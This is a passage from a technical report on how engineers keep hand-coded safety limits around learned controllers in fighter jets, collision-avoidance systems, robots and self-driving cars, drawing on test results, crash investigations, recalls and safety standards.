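The designers also had to decide how late a recovery should start. Previous efforts had defined a nuisance recovery by height above the ground, but Auto GCAS uses the time available. Zero time available means that a recovery starting now would just scrape the terrain. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they felt they had to, and rated their anxiety. The designers concluded that pilots would accept a recovery that began with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up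 by then.

A margin set in time works better than one set in height because an aircraft loses height faster in a steeper dive. At 200 m/s, an aircraft diving at 30 degrees loses 100 metres of height each second, or about 150 metres in 1.5 seconds. At 5 degrees it loses about 17 metres each second, or about 26 metres in 1.5 seconds. A fixed margin of 150 metres would suit the steep dive but would trigger the system constantly in low, shallow flight.

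Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to earn their trust. The pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre, which matched their training, and two arrows on the head-up display that converge as a recovery approaches. But the arrows could encourage pilots to fly closer to the ground, and pilots who expect the system to step in every time may take more risks. For low-level missions, pilots can select a setting with smaller buffers and less protection.

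In testing that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. That is about 16 per flight, so the test pilots must have been triggering them deliberately. The result is good evidence that the manoeuvre works, since a failure rate above about one in 560 would probably have produced at least one failure. It is much weaker evidence of how often the system would intervene wrongly on an ordinary mission.

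The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in 2014 and to F-35s in 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that it can prevent 98 percent of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes how engineers changed the system's predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers after the original tests, aiming to widen its protection while reducing nuisance activations.

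A related system that also prevents mid-air collisions has made less progress. The laboratory flight-tested it successfully in 2017, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* explains that the jets lacked a suitable encrypted data link for sharing their positions. The rule was ready, but it needed those positions as an input. Auto GCAS doesn't have this problem because terrain is fixed and already mapped.

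### Learned pilots inside the X-62A's limits

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. In December 2022, learned agents flew it for more than 17 hours, according to ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy* (2023). DARPA (2023), which ran the programme, says four developers supplied different agents: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

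The school had upgraded the aircraft's computers for the purpose but left its "safety trips" unchanged. According to The Air Current, this system was first proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every flight counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

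The agents had taught themselves to dogfight in billions of simulated engagements. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that these simulations left out the loads that would break a real airframe and the developers added structural limits before the live flights. The agents' simulated victories over human pilots may therefore have relied partly on manoeuvres that no real F-16 could survive. The simulated cars in Tartu had the same problem at first.

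In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. A fixed filter makes it practical to rewrite software this often.

The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said that the safety pilots never had to take control away from the AI. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), the AI also never violated human norms for safe flight. Hefron's statement does not rule out that a safety trip disconnected an agent before a pilot had to intervene. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision, and a safety pilot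 would have had almost no time to notice and correct a mistake.

### A gentler filter on the same aircraft

A safety trip ends the experiment, much as a basic Simplex filter replaces a command completely. In September 2024 the school tested a less abrupt filter called Guardrails, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe. It mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn away from danger:

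command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the margin that would remain if the backup manoeuvre began now, and β sets how sharply the filter responds. λ is close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot notices nothing, and reaches 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. If λ is 0.8 and the pilot commands 0.5g to push the nose down while the backup commands 1.5g, the aircraft gets 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.3g and starts to level out.

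In 14 tests over five flights, pilots tried to break through a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a boundary around an area of airspace, but never succeeded. The filter let the aircraft exceed its 4g load limit by fractions of a g, because the controls responded in a more complicated way than the filter modelled. It also began to intervene well above the floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the limit. Stronger intervention would have smoothed out the bobbing but left the pilot with less control. Singletary runs a company that develops such filters, but the paper reports these faults openly.

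A human flew all 14 tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) comes closest to testing a learned controller. It used a similar filter to supervise a neural network trained by trial and error, but only in simulation, on a model of the X-62A derived from flight data.

The Air Force has since given learned agents more to do. In April 2026 an agent used live infrared sensor data to intercept another aircraft 27 times in eight flights, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. Kohler (2026), in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that a parallel programme installed another company's agent and tested "enhanced safety rules" that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. Better agents have therefore led the Air Force to write more envelope rules, at least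 on this aircraft. Test pilots were again on board to disengage the agent when Lockheed Martin tested missile-evasion software on the X-62, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

Uncrewed combat aircraft, such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, taxi, take off, follow waypoints and land with no one on board, so they can't fall back on a pilot as the X-62A can. A safety trip would have to hand control to another program that could fly the aircraft home or at least keep it somewhere safe, which is a much larger job than pulling up from a dive.

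### Collision avoidance before and after ACAS X

Large passenger aircraft carry TCAS II, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), the US Congress made TCAS II compulsory after a mid-air collision over Cerritos, California.

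Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS II by hand, and revising it became very laborious. Version 7 alone contained more than 300 changes, and *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7 Volume I* (1999) describes testing them on about two million simulated encounters. Kochenderfer (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, writes that the logic contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". Deleting one of these rules could cause an accident, a risk that Stockfish's maintainers don't face.

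False alarms were another reason to replace TCAS II. It sometimes alerts pilots to aircraft that are intentionally and safely separated from their own, and Kuchar and Drumm (2007) warn in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* that pilots who lose trust in the system may ignore it.

Its successor, ACAS X, comes in several versions, including ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xu for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers no longer write down what to advise in each situation. They write a model of how aircraft are likely to move and assign a cost to each bad outcome, and a computer works out the cheapest advice in advance. The expected cost of giving advice a in situation s is

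Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′).

The first term is the immediate cost, such as disturbing the pilots. The second adds up the costs of all the situations s′ that might follow, each weighted by its probability, assuming the system gives the best advice from then on. The computer works backwards from the end of each possible encounter and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up its current situation and gives the advice with the lowest cost.

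Suppose that an alert carries a penalty of 1, a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000, and an alert prevents nine out of ten near collisions. If the risk without an alert is one in 1,000, the expected penalty is 10 without an alert and 1 + 1 = 2 with one, so the system should issue the alert. If the risk is one in 20,000, the expected penalty is 0.5 without an alert and 1.05 with one, so it should not. TCAS II's engineers had to balance safety against false alarms rule by rule, but that balance now depends on a few numbers.

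MGHPCC's *ACAS X* misleadingly describes this as machine learning. The table comes from optimisation over a model that people wrote, not from training on flight data. The hand-coded constraint has moved from the rules into the model and its cost function, somewhat as TerraZero's developers turned the stop-sign rule into a penalty. Unlike a trained driving policy, the table gives an exact answer for every situation it lists, and engineers can inspect each one.

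### Compressing the table into neural networks

The table's main drawback is its size. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output of the optimisation at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers had cut the horizontal table for ACAS Xu by a factor of about 180, it exceeded 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

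Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) gives their total size as less than 3 megabytes. The networks take over a job whose whole purpose is safety, and they are judged against the table they replace.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the table, counting situations that need no action separately from those that need a turn.

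| Network | Agreement where no action is needed | Agreement where a turn is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 59.9% |

The networks are much less reliable in situations that require a turn, which are the ones the system exists to handle. An overall score would hide this, as it did for sums of money in the speech experiments. If 95 percent of situations needed no action, the first network would agree with the table 95.7 percent of the time while disagreeing with it on more than two in five of the turns. Not every disagreement is dangerous, since the table may specify a strong left turn and the network a weak one. The percentages don't separate such cases from turns towards the other aircraft.

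Agreement at single points also doesn't settle what happens over a whole encounter, because each piece of advice changes the aircraft's course and so affects the next. Later correct advice may make up for an earlier mistake, or come too late. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed complete encounters and concluded that the compressed version was unsafe.

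Formal verification helps only in part. Christensen and colleagues note that the tool Reluplex proved ten safety properties of early ACAS Xu networks, but its computing time grows exponentially with network size. Proving that a network never advises a turn in one kind of encounter is also much easier than proving that it matches the table everywhere.

### Keeping the table where the network fails

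A hybrid design called a Safety Net combines the network with a small part of the original table. An earlier study, which Christensen and colleagues summarise, built one as follows:

1. The researchers divided the possible situations into boxes, each covering a small range of distances and angles.
2. For each box, verification software checked whether all the advice the network could give there was consistent with the table.
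3. If the software couldn't confirm this, the researchers stored the table's entries for that box.
4. In flight, the system looks for its situation among the stored boxes first, and consults the network only if it finds nothing.

The network matched the table in about 95 percent of cases. The stored entries took up at most 162 kilobytes, compared with at least 122 megabytes for the network. But the study covered only cases where both aircraft flew at fixed speeds and no time remained before they lost vertical separation.

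Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran the network on every entry in the table, instead of verifying boxes, and stored each entry it got wrong. The best networks had three to five layers of about 50 to 100 nodes and reproduced at least 97 percent of the entries. Together, the network and the stored entries were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for turns, and more than ten times smaller than the table for climbs and descents. The full ACAS X tables can be up to 10,000 times larger than these simplified ones, so it isn't clear that the method would shrink them enough for use in an aircraft.

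The hybrid matches the table at every entry by construction, but aircraft also fly between entries. If the table has entries at 2,000 and 2,500 feet, checking both doesn't show what the network will advise at 2,250. The earlier study's boxes cover these gaps. With the newer method, engineers can avoid the problem by rounding each measurement to the nearest entry before giving it to the network.

Unlike Simplex, a Safety Net requires engineers to find all the network's errors before the flight, and they have to search again and make a new list whenever the network is retrained. But the aircraft doesn't have to predict anything while it flies, and a poor network needs more memory without making the aircraft less safe.

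Boniol and colleagues question whether the network is necessary. They compress the table with binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions that share any identical parts. They write each situation as 30 binary digits, so a path through a diagram has at most 30 questions. One of the five tables has nearly 90 million entries, and its diagrams have 483,638 question points after software finds a good order for the questions. The diagrams give the same advice as the table in every situation, but omit the underlying scores.

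This works because neighbouring situations usually call for the same advice, which makes the table very repetitive. It wouldn't work for camera images. When engineers already have the right answers in a table, a learned component is only one way to store them, and it is the one that introduces errors. None of these methods can correct the table, so if it was built on a wrong model of how aircraft move, a perfect copy will give the same bad advice.

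### Cooling plants and insulin pumps

In a data centre, a learned controller has much more time to recover from a mistake. Google DeepMind's 2018 system used neural networks to predict how the cooling plant's settings would affect its energy use, then chose the settings predicted to use the least energy within the operators' limits. The plant's existing control system checked the settings before applying them. Operators could leave AI control at any time, returning the plant to its ordinary hand-coded rules. In 2022, Luo and colleagues took a similar approach to cooling commercial buildings, using reinforcement learning.

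Suppose the operators allow cooling water between 6 and 12 °C and the network selects 13 °C to save power. The local controller can reject that setting or supply water at 12 °C instead. The rule needs only a thermometer and doesn't depend on recognising anything, and the old control program is a good fallback because it ran the plant before the network did. Few learned systems are this easy to constrain. Success is usually measured by energy savings, which show how well the network works within its limits but not how often it selected settings outside them.

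Insulin delivery leaves less room for error. In 2024 Kovatchev and colleagues tested a neural network that imitates an existing insulin controller, as the ACAS Xu networks imitate a table. In their randomised crossover trial, each participant used both controllers in random order, so differences between patients didn't distort the comparison. Such trials usually measure time in range, the share of the day that a patient's blood sugar stays within set limits. Time in range is a sensible measure of treatment, but a single large overdose would barely change it.

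A hard limit on the insulin dose would guard against an overdose, but not an underdose. Stopping the pump isn't always safe either, as with the simulated pancreas that Phan and colleagues tested. An F-16 heading for the ground always needs to pull up, but the safe action for a pump depends on the patient's condition.

### Figure's humanoid robot

*Introducing Helix 02*, from the American robotics company Figure, states that a single neural network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ in the company's humanoid robot. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports that the old code handled balance and coordination. The new network has 10 million parameters and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human movement and in over 200,000 parallel simulations.

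Most of the deleted code was probably competence rules, though these can affect safety too, since a robot that loses its balance can fall on someone. Figure says that the network makes every movement smooth, safe and stable, which treats safety as something the robot has learned. Its announcement describes fingertip sensors that can feel three grams and a hand that adjusts its grip, but mentions no maximum force or stop function. The robot may well have both in its motor controllers, where they would survive the deletion, just as comma's limits survived on a separate chip. Figure has also published no error rates for the new network, and the number of lines it deleted doesn't show whether the robot became safer.

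## Accident investigations and recalls

Investigators of a serious crash can obtain records that makers of driving systems normally keep private, so their reports often describe safety rules in more detail than the makers do. Two of the most detailed reports cover crashes that injured or killed pedestrians, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023. Uber's engineers had switched off one braking rule and delayed another before the Tempe crash. In San Francisco, a rule that the robotaxi company Cruise had kept worsened the pedestrian's injuries.

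### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. A test operator was in the driver's seat. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The table is based on the car's own data.

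| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the last two predictions |
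| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds and gradual slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

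The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash, but the program never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that didn't consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. The program was also designed to discard an object's earlier positions whenever the object's classification changed, which made the error worse. It therefore kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement.

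### The one-second delay

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the program held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It didn't alert the operator when the delay began. If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits after the delay, it braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because the engineers hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

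Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because a false alarm could cause a violent and unnecessary manoeuvre. Its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these 25 followed unnecessary braking. Cruise later had the kind of trouble Uber feared. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car had braked hard.

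A delay does reduce the harm from false interventions, but it delays the justified ones just as much. When the delay began in Tempe, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 19.3 m/s. Police estimated that it could slow at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to act, the car would have covered 5.8 metres first and then reached her at

√(19.3² − 2 × 9 × 16.2) ≈ 9 m/s,

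or about 20 mph instead of 39. She might also have walked clear while the car was slowing.

Uber relied on the operator as its fallback. She had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each test car.

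### Volvo's emergency braking

The car also had Volvo's City Safety system, which warns of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Uber's program switched City Safety off whenever it took control of the car. Uber and Volvo gave two engineering reasons, neither of which implied that the car no longer needed the braking rule. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to choose between competing commands.

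Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The car missed her in 17 variations, because slowing gave her time to walk past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and because the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety was designed to avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian.

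When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it left City Safety on. It had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which braking command should take priority. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed the car to brake hard even when it couldn't avoid a crash, and raised the limit on how fast braking could increase from 5 to 20 m/s³. The higher limit cut the time the car needed to reach its maximum braking of 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to 0.35 seconds. In Tempe, the car had 1.2 seconds left before impact.

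Uber's software now also kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and avoided the crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before. The false-alarm result is therefore weak evidence of how the change would work at the original speed.

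In the Tempe crash, perception failed first. Two bad rules then used up the time in which the car could have recovered: one discarded an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and the other delayed braking. Volvo's rule-based emergency braking system, City Safety, was switched off. It might have made up for the other failures because it had its own radar, camera and software, so it didn't depend on Uber's changing classifications.

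### Cruise's pull-over rule

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an unoccupied Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

The car's second movement was by design. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that, after a collision, part of the software determined whether the car should stay where it was or pull over out of traffic, based on what the car had hit, which side had taken the impact and how severe the impact seemed. The rule was meant to limit both danger and disruption to traffic, so it was only partly a safety constraint.

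Cruise (2024) released a partly redacted analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. According to Exponent, the crash unfolded as follows:

1. The car began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact, because something it couldn't identify occupied the road ahead.
2. It hit the woman at 18.6 mph. Of her body, the lidar sensors could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, and the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
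3. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact. For a frontal impact, the rule would have kept it there. For a side impact, the rule told it to stop in the outermost lane.
4. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map meant that the software didn't accept the position. After a twentieth of a second, the car set off again.
5. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.
6. A fault check detected that the left rear wheel was no longer turning in step with the others. It began to stop the car 5.8 seconds after impact, and the car came to rest three seconds later.

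The pull-over rule worked as written on two false inputs, the side of the impact and the car's lane. A braking rule that receives the wrong distance has the same weakness. The pull-over rule would still have been flawed with better perception. After a collision, Cruise's software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, so it was already handling the crash as a possible collision with a person when it moved the car.

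In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that a car in this situation should wait for a remote operator to check the scene. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make its cars move quickly. A short wait would have blocked one lane, a minor harm compared with the risk of driving over someone.

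The fault check limited the harm. Koopman says the car might otherwise have dragged the woman up to 100 feet. The check needed only wheel speeds, so it worked without detecting a person. Cruise had designed it to catch malfunctions, so its success here was partly luck.

### What happened before the impact

Perception and prediction had also contributed to the first impact. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the woman if it had braked 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. By then the software was recognising her only intermittently, and it braked about half a second too late. Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit her as well. Koopman accepts that the Nissan's driver behaved badly but points out that the robotaxi had tracked both the Nissan and the woman without recognising that they were about to collide.

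The robotaxi may also have lacked a coded limit on accelerating towards an occupied crosswalk. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, before the Nissan hit her. A learned model correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. But Koopman notes that California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as needed for the pedestrian's safety. With a limit on acceleration, the car would have been moving more slowly when she landed in front of it.

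California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and updated the part that detects collisions. The cars could still pull over after a crash, but Cruise said that a car with the new software would have stayed still in the San Francisco crash. NHTSA had been investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, after two crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The recall didn't resolve that broader question because it changed how the cars respond to a collision, not how they drive around pedestrians.

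### Tesla's rolling stop

Teslas rolled through stop signs before the 2022 recall because engineers had coded the behaviour. The engineers could list the seven conditions for it, so nobody had to reconstruct the cause. According to Tesla's filing with NHTSA, the company decided on the recall a day after its second meeting with the regulator and expected to start disabling the function by software update in early February.

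The cars read the signs correctly, and the program had a rule about them, but the rule included an exception that the law doesn't allow. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function, and Insurance Journal (2022) quotes Musk's reply that "there were no safety issues" with it. The recall therefore shows that Tesla deliberately broke a traffic rule, but not that this harmed anyone.

The larger recall of February 2023 covered more kinds of behaviour. Besides incomplete stops, Fortune lists driving straight from a turn-only lane and failing to follow speed limits. Tesla's city driving still relied heavily on hand-written code at the time, so having rules in code didn't ensure that the car obeyed traffic law.

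### Tesla and red lights

NHTSA opened the next major investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), on 7 October 2025, after Tesla had switched to a learned driver. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA had counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. The table shows the main types of report. Some complaints describe more than one kind of violation.

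| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Media reports | Crash reports filed under NHTSA's standing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to obey or correctly detect a red light | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Entering or turning towards opposing traffic | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 1 | 4 |

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla on 3 December, listed increased totals of 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 crash reports. The case was still a preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA had not found a defect.

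These violations may not be due to the removal of coded rules, because the investigation covers every version of Full Self-Driving, including older ones with hand-written driving code. One of the alleged faults, driving straight on from a turn-only lane, was already part of the 2023 recall. To attribute the violations to the learned system, NHTSA would need to count the incidents for each software version and compare each count with the distance driven on that version. It has asked Tesla for the software version in each incident and for the miles driven each month with the system on.

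A car can also run a red light for different reasons. If it doesn't detect that the light is red, perception has failed, and a coded rule against entering on red would fail too unless it had a source of information other than the network. If it detects the red light and goes anyway, the system lacks an effective rule, and a safety filter could stop the car. If it obeys a signal meant for another lane, it may have read the colour correctly but applied it to the wrong lane.

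The reports suggest more than one cause. Some owners said that the display showed the wrong signal, which suggests that perception failed. In other incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely for a red light and then driven into the intersection before the light changed. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so something about its layout or signals may have caused the failures there. NHTSA says Tesla has since taken action at that intersection, but a fix for one intersection may not help at others with the same problem.

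NHTSA designed its request to distinguish between these causes. For each crash, the agency asks what the system perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. It also asks for recordings of the central display. Such evidence may become scarcer because version 15 no longer displays the objects it has detected.

The investigation also covers whether drivers had time to intervene. The driver is a weak safeguard if the car stops normally for a red light and then suddenly drives off.

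NHTSA is looking at perception more directly in a separate case about fog, glare and other poor visibility, which it has upgraded from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the agency is also reviewing a newer complaint, a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis, a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles, speed in school zones. This is only an allegation, and even if it is correct, the fault could lie in the speed the car chooses or in failing to detect that a school zone is active.

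### Waymo and school buses

Late in 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and further violations followed. Waymo checks every planned path against traffic law, so a completely missing rule is a less likely explanation.

The law on school buses is harder to code than a speed limit. The software has to recognise the bus, read its flashing lights and extended stop arm, and work out whether traffic on the car's side of the road has to stop. The checking layer could approve an illegal path because of a mistake in any of these steps or because of a badly written rule, such as one that let the car stop briefly and then continue while the arm was still out. The recall and the later violations show that the first repair was incomplete and that even a separate check on every path can let illegal driving through, but they don't by themselves reveal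 which kind of error occurred.

### Crashes that didn't happen

Accident reports alone may not distinguish a very good safety rule from a useless one, because they leave out the crashes that a rule prevents. Suppose a braking rule applies in 100 dangerous situations and prevents 99 crashes. Investigators receive one report, describing the rule's only failure. They would receive the same report about a rule that applied in one dangerous situation and failed.

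The Tempe investigation has this limitation. Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The NTSB could analyse the one fatal encounter to a fraction of a second, but it couldn't count how often City Safety would have prevented a crash or braked unnecessarily in the others. Volvo's result of 17 out of 20 applies only to variations of that one crash, where the missing system would have been useful.

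Cruise's pull-over rule might look better if every collision where it applied were counted. Cruise says its cars pulled over after a collision "in many cases", but it doesn't say how many, or how often moving prevented another vehicle from hitting a stationary robotaxi. Before the recall, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out when the fault could recur. Engineers could use the same method to estimate how often the rule had helped, though they would have to simulate what would have happened if each car had stayed where it was.

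Tesla's mileage data would let NHTSA calculate how often drivers report violations, but not how often a coded limit prevented one. Auto GCAS on fighter jets is a rare exception because its rescues are conspicuous enough for the Air Force to count.

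## What safety standards and regulators require

Standards and regulations impose duties before an accident, so they might preserve a hand-coded constraint that a manufacturer would otherwise delete. Some standards for chemical plants and aircraft require a safety function separate from the main controller. Rules for cars mostly require certain behaviour, or evidence that the car is safe enough, and a manufacturer can often meet such requirements with a learned component.

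### Separate protection in plants and aircraft

IEC 61511, an international standard for chemical plants, refineries and similar sites, separates control from protection. For example, a control system might keep a reactor at the right pressure, while a protection system with its own pressure sensor, logic and valve cuts off the feed if the pressure passes a fixed limit. The standard requires enough independence between the two that a fault in the control system can't disable the protection, unless engineers build the control system to the same safety requirements. Engineers usually write the protection logic in a restricted language that is easy to check, such as ladder diagrams.

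A plant owner can therefore let a neural network control the pressure without verifying the network itself, but still has to know how often the protection system will have to act. Suppose the old controller lets the pressure reach the limit once in 10 years and the protection system fails one time in 100. The reactor then exceeds the limit about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller lets the pressure reach the limit every year, the reactor exceeds it about once in 100 years, even though the protection system hasn't changed.

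ASTM F3269, a voluntary practice for aircraft, applies the Simplex architecture to functions that are too complex to certify in the usual way. Developers must build the decision module and the fallback controller to a high standard of assurance, but the complex function doesn't have to meet that standard. A developer who uses F3269 can't later remove these safeguards, because they are the reason for trusting an unverified network in flight.

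### Standards based on a safety case

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the argument has to cover, but leaves the design to the developer. The evidence could include a coded stop-sign rule or a long record of correct stops by an end-to-end model.

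ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, takes a similar approach to AI in road vehicles. Engineers set safety requirements for the learned component, control the quality of its training data and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They may add monitors or backup systems, but the standard doesn't rule out a fully learned design.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers both approaches, AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without requiring any. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, that would contain requirements. The European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning is closer to UL 4600 because it concentrates on evidence about how developers trained and tested a model. Where that evidence has gaps, the guidance suggests monitoring the model's output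 and switching to a traditional backup.

### Numerical limits for driver assistance

Binding road rules contain more specific limits. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies to systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. It came into force on 22 September 2024 for the countries that apply it. The table lists some limits from the original text and the information a coded check would need.

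| Subject | Limit | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration in a lane | 3 m/s² for cars, with some exceptions | The car's own motion |
| Sideways jerk, averaged over half a second | 5 m/s³ | The car's own motion |
| Force a driver needs to override the steering | 50 newtons at most | Force on the steering wheel |
| Changing lanes in front of another vehicle | The other vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² | That vehicle's distance and speed |
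| Driver looking away | Warning after 5 seconds at most | The driver's gaze |

The acceleration limit is close to the roughly 2.5 m/s² that openpilot's firmware allows under ISO standards.

The lane-change rule works much like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If the car travels at speed v and a vehicle approaches from behind at a higher speed w, the gap at the start of the manoeuvre has to be at least

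D = (w − v)A + (w − v)²/(2 × 3) + v × 1.

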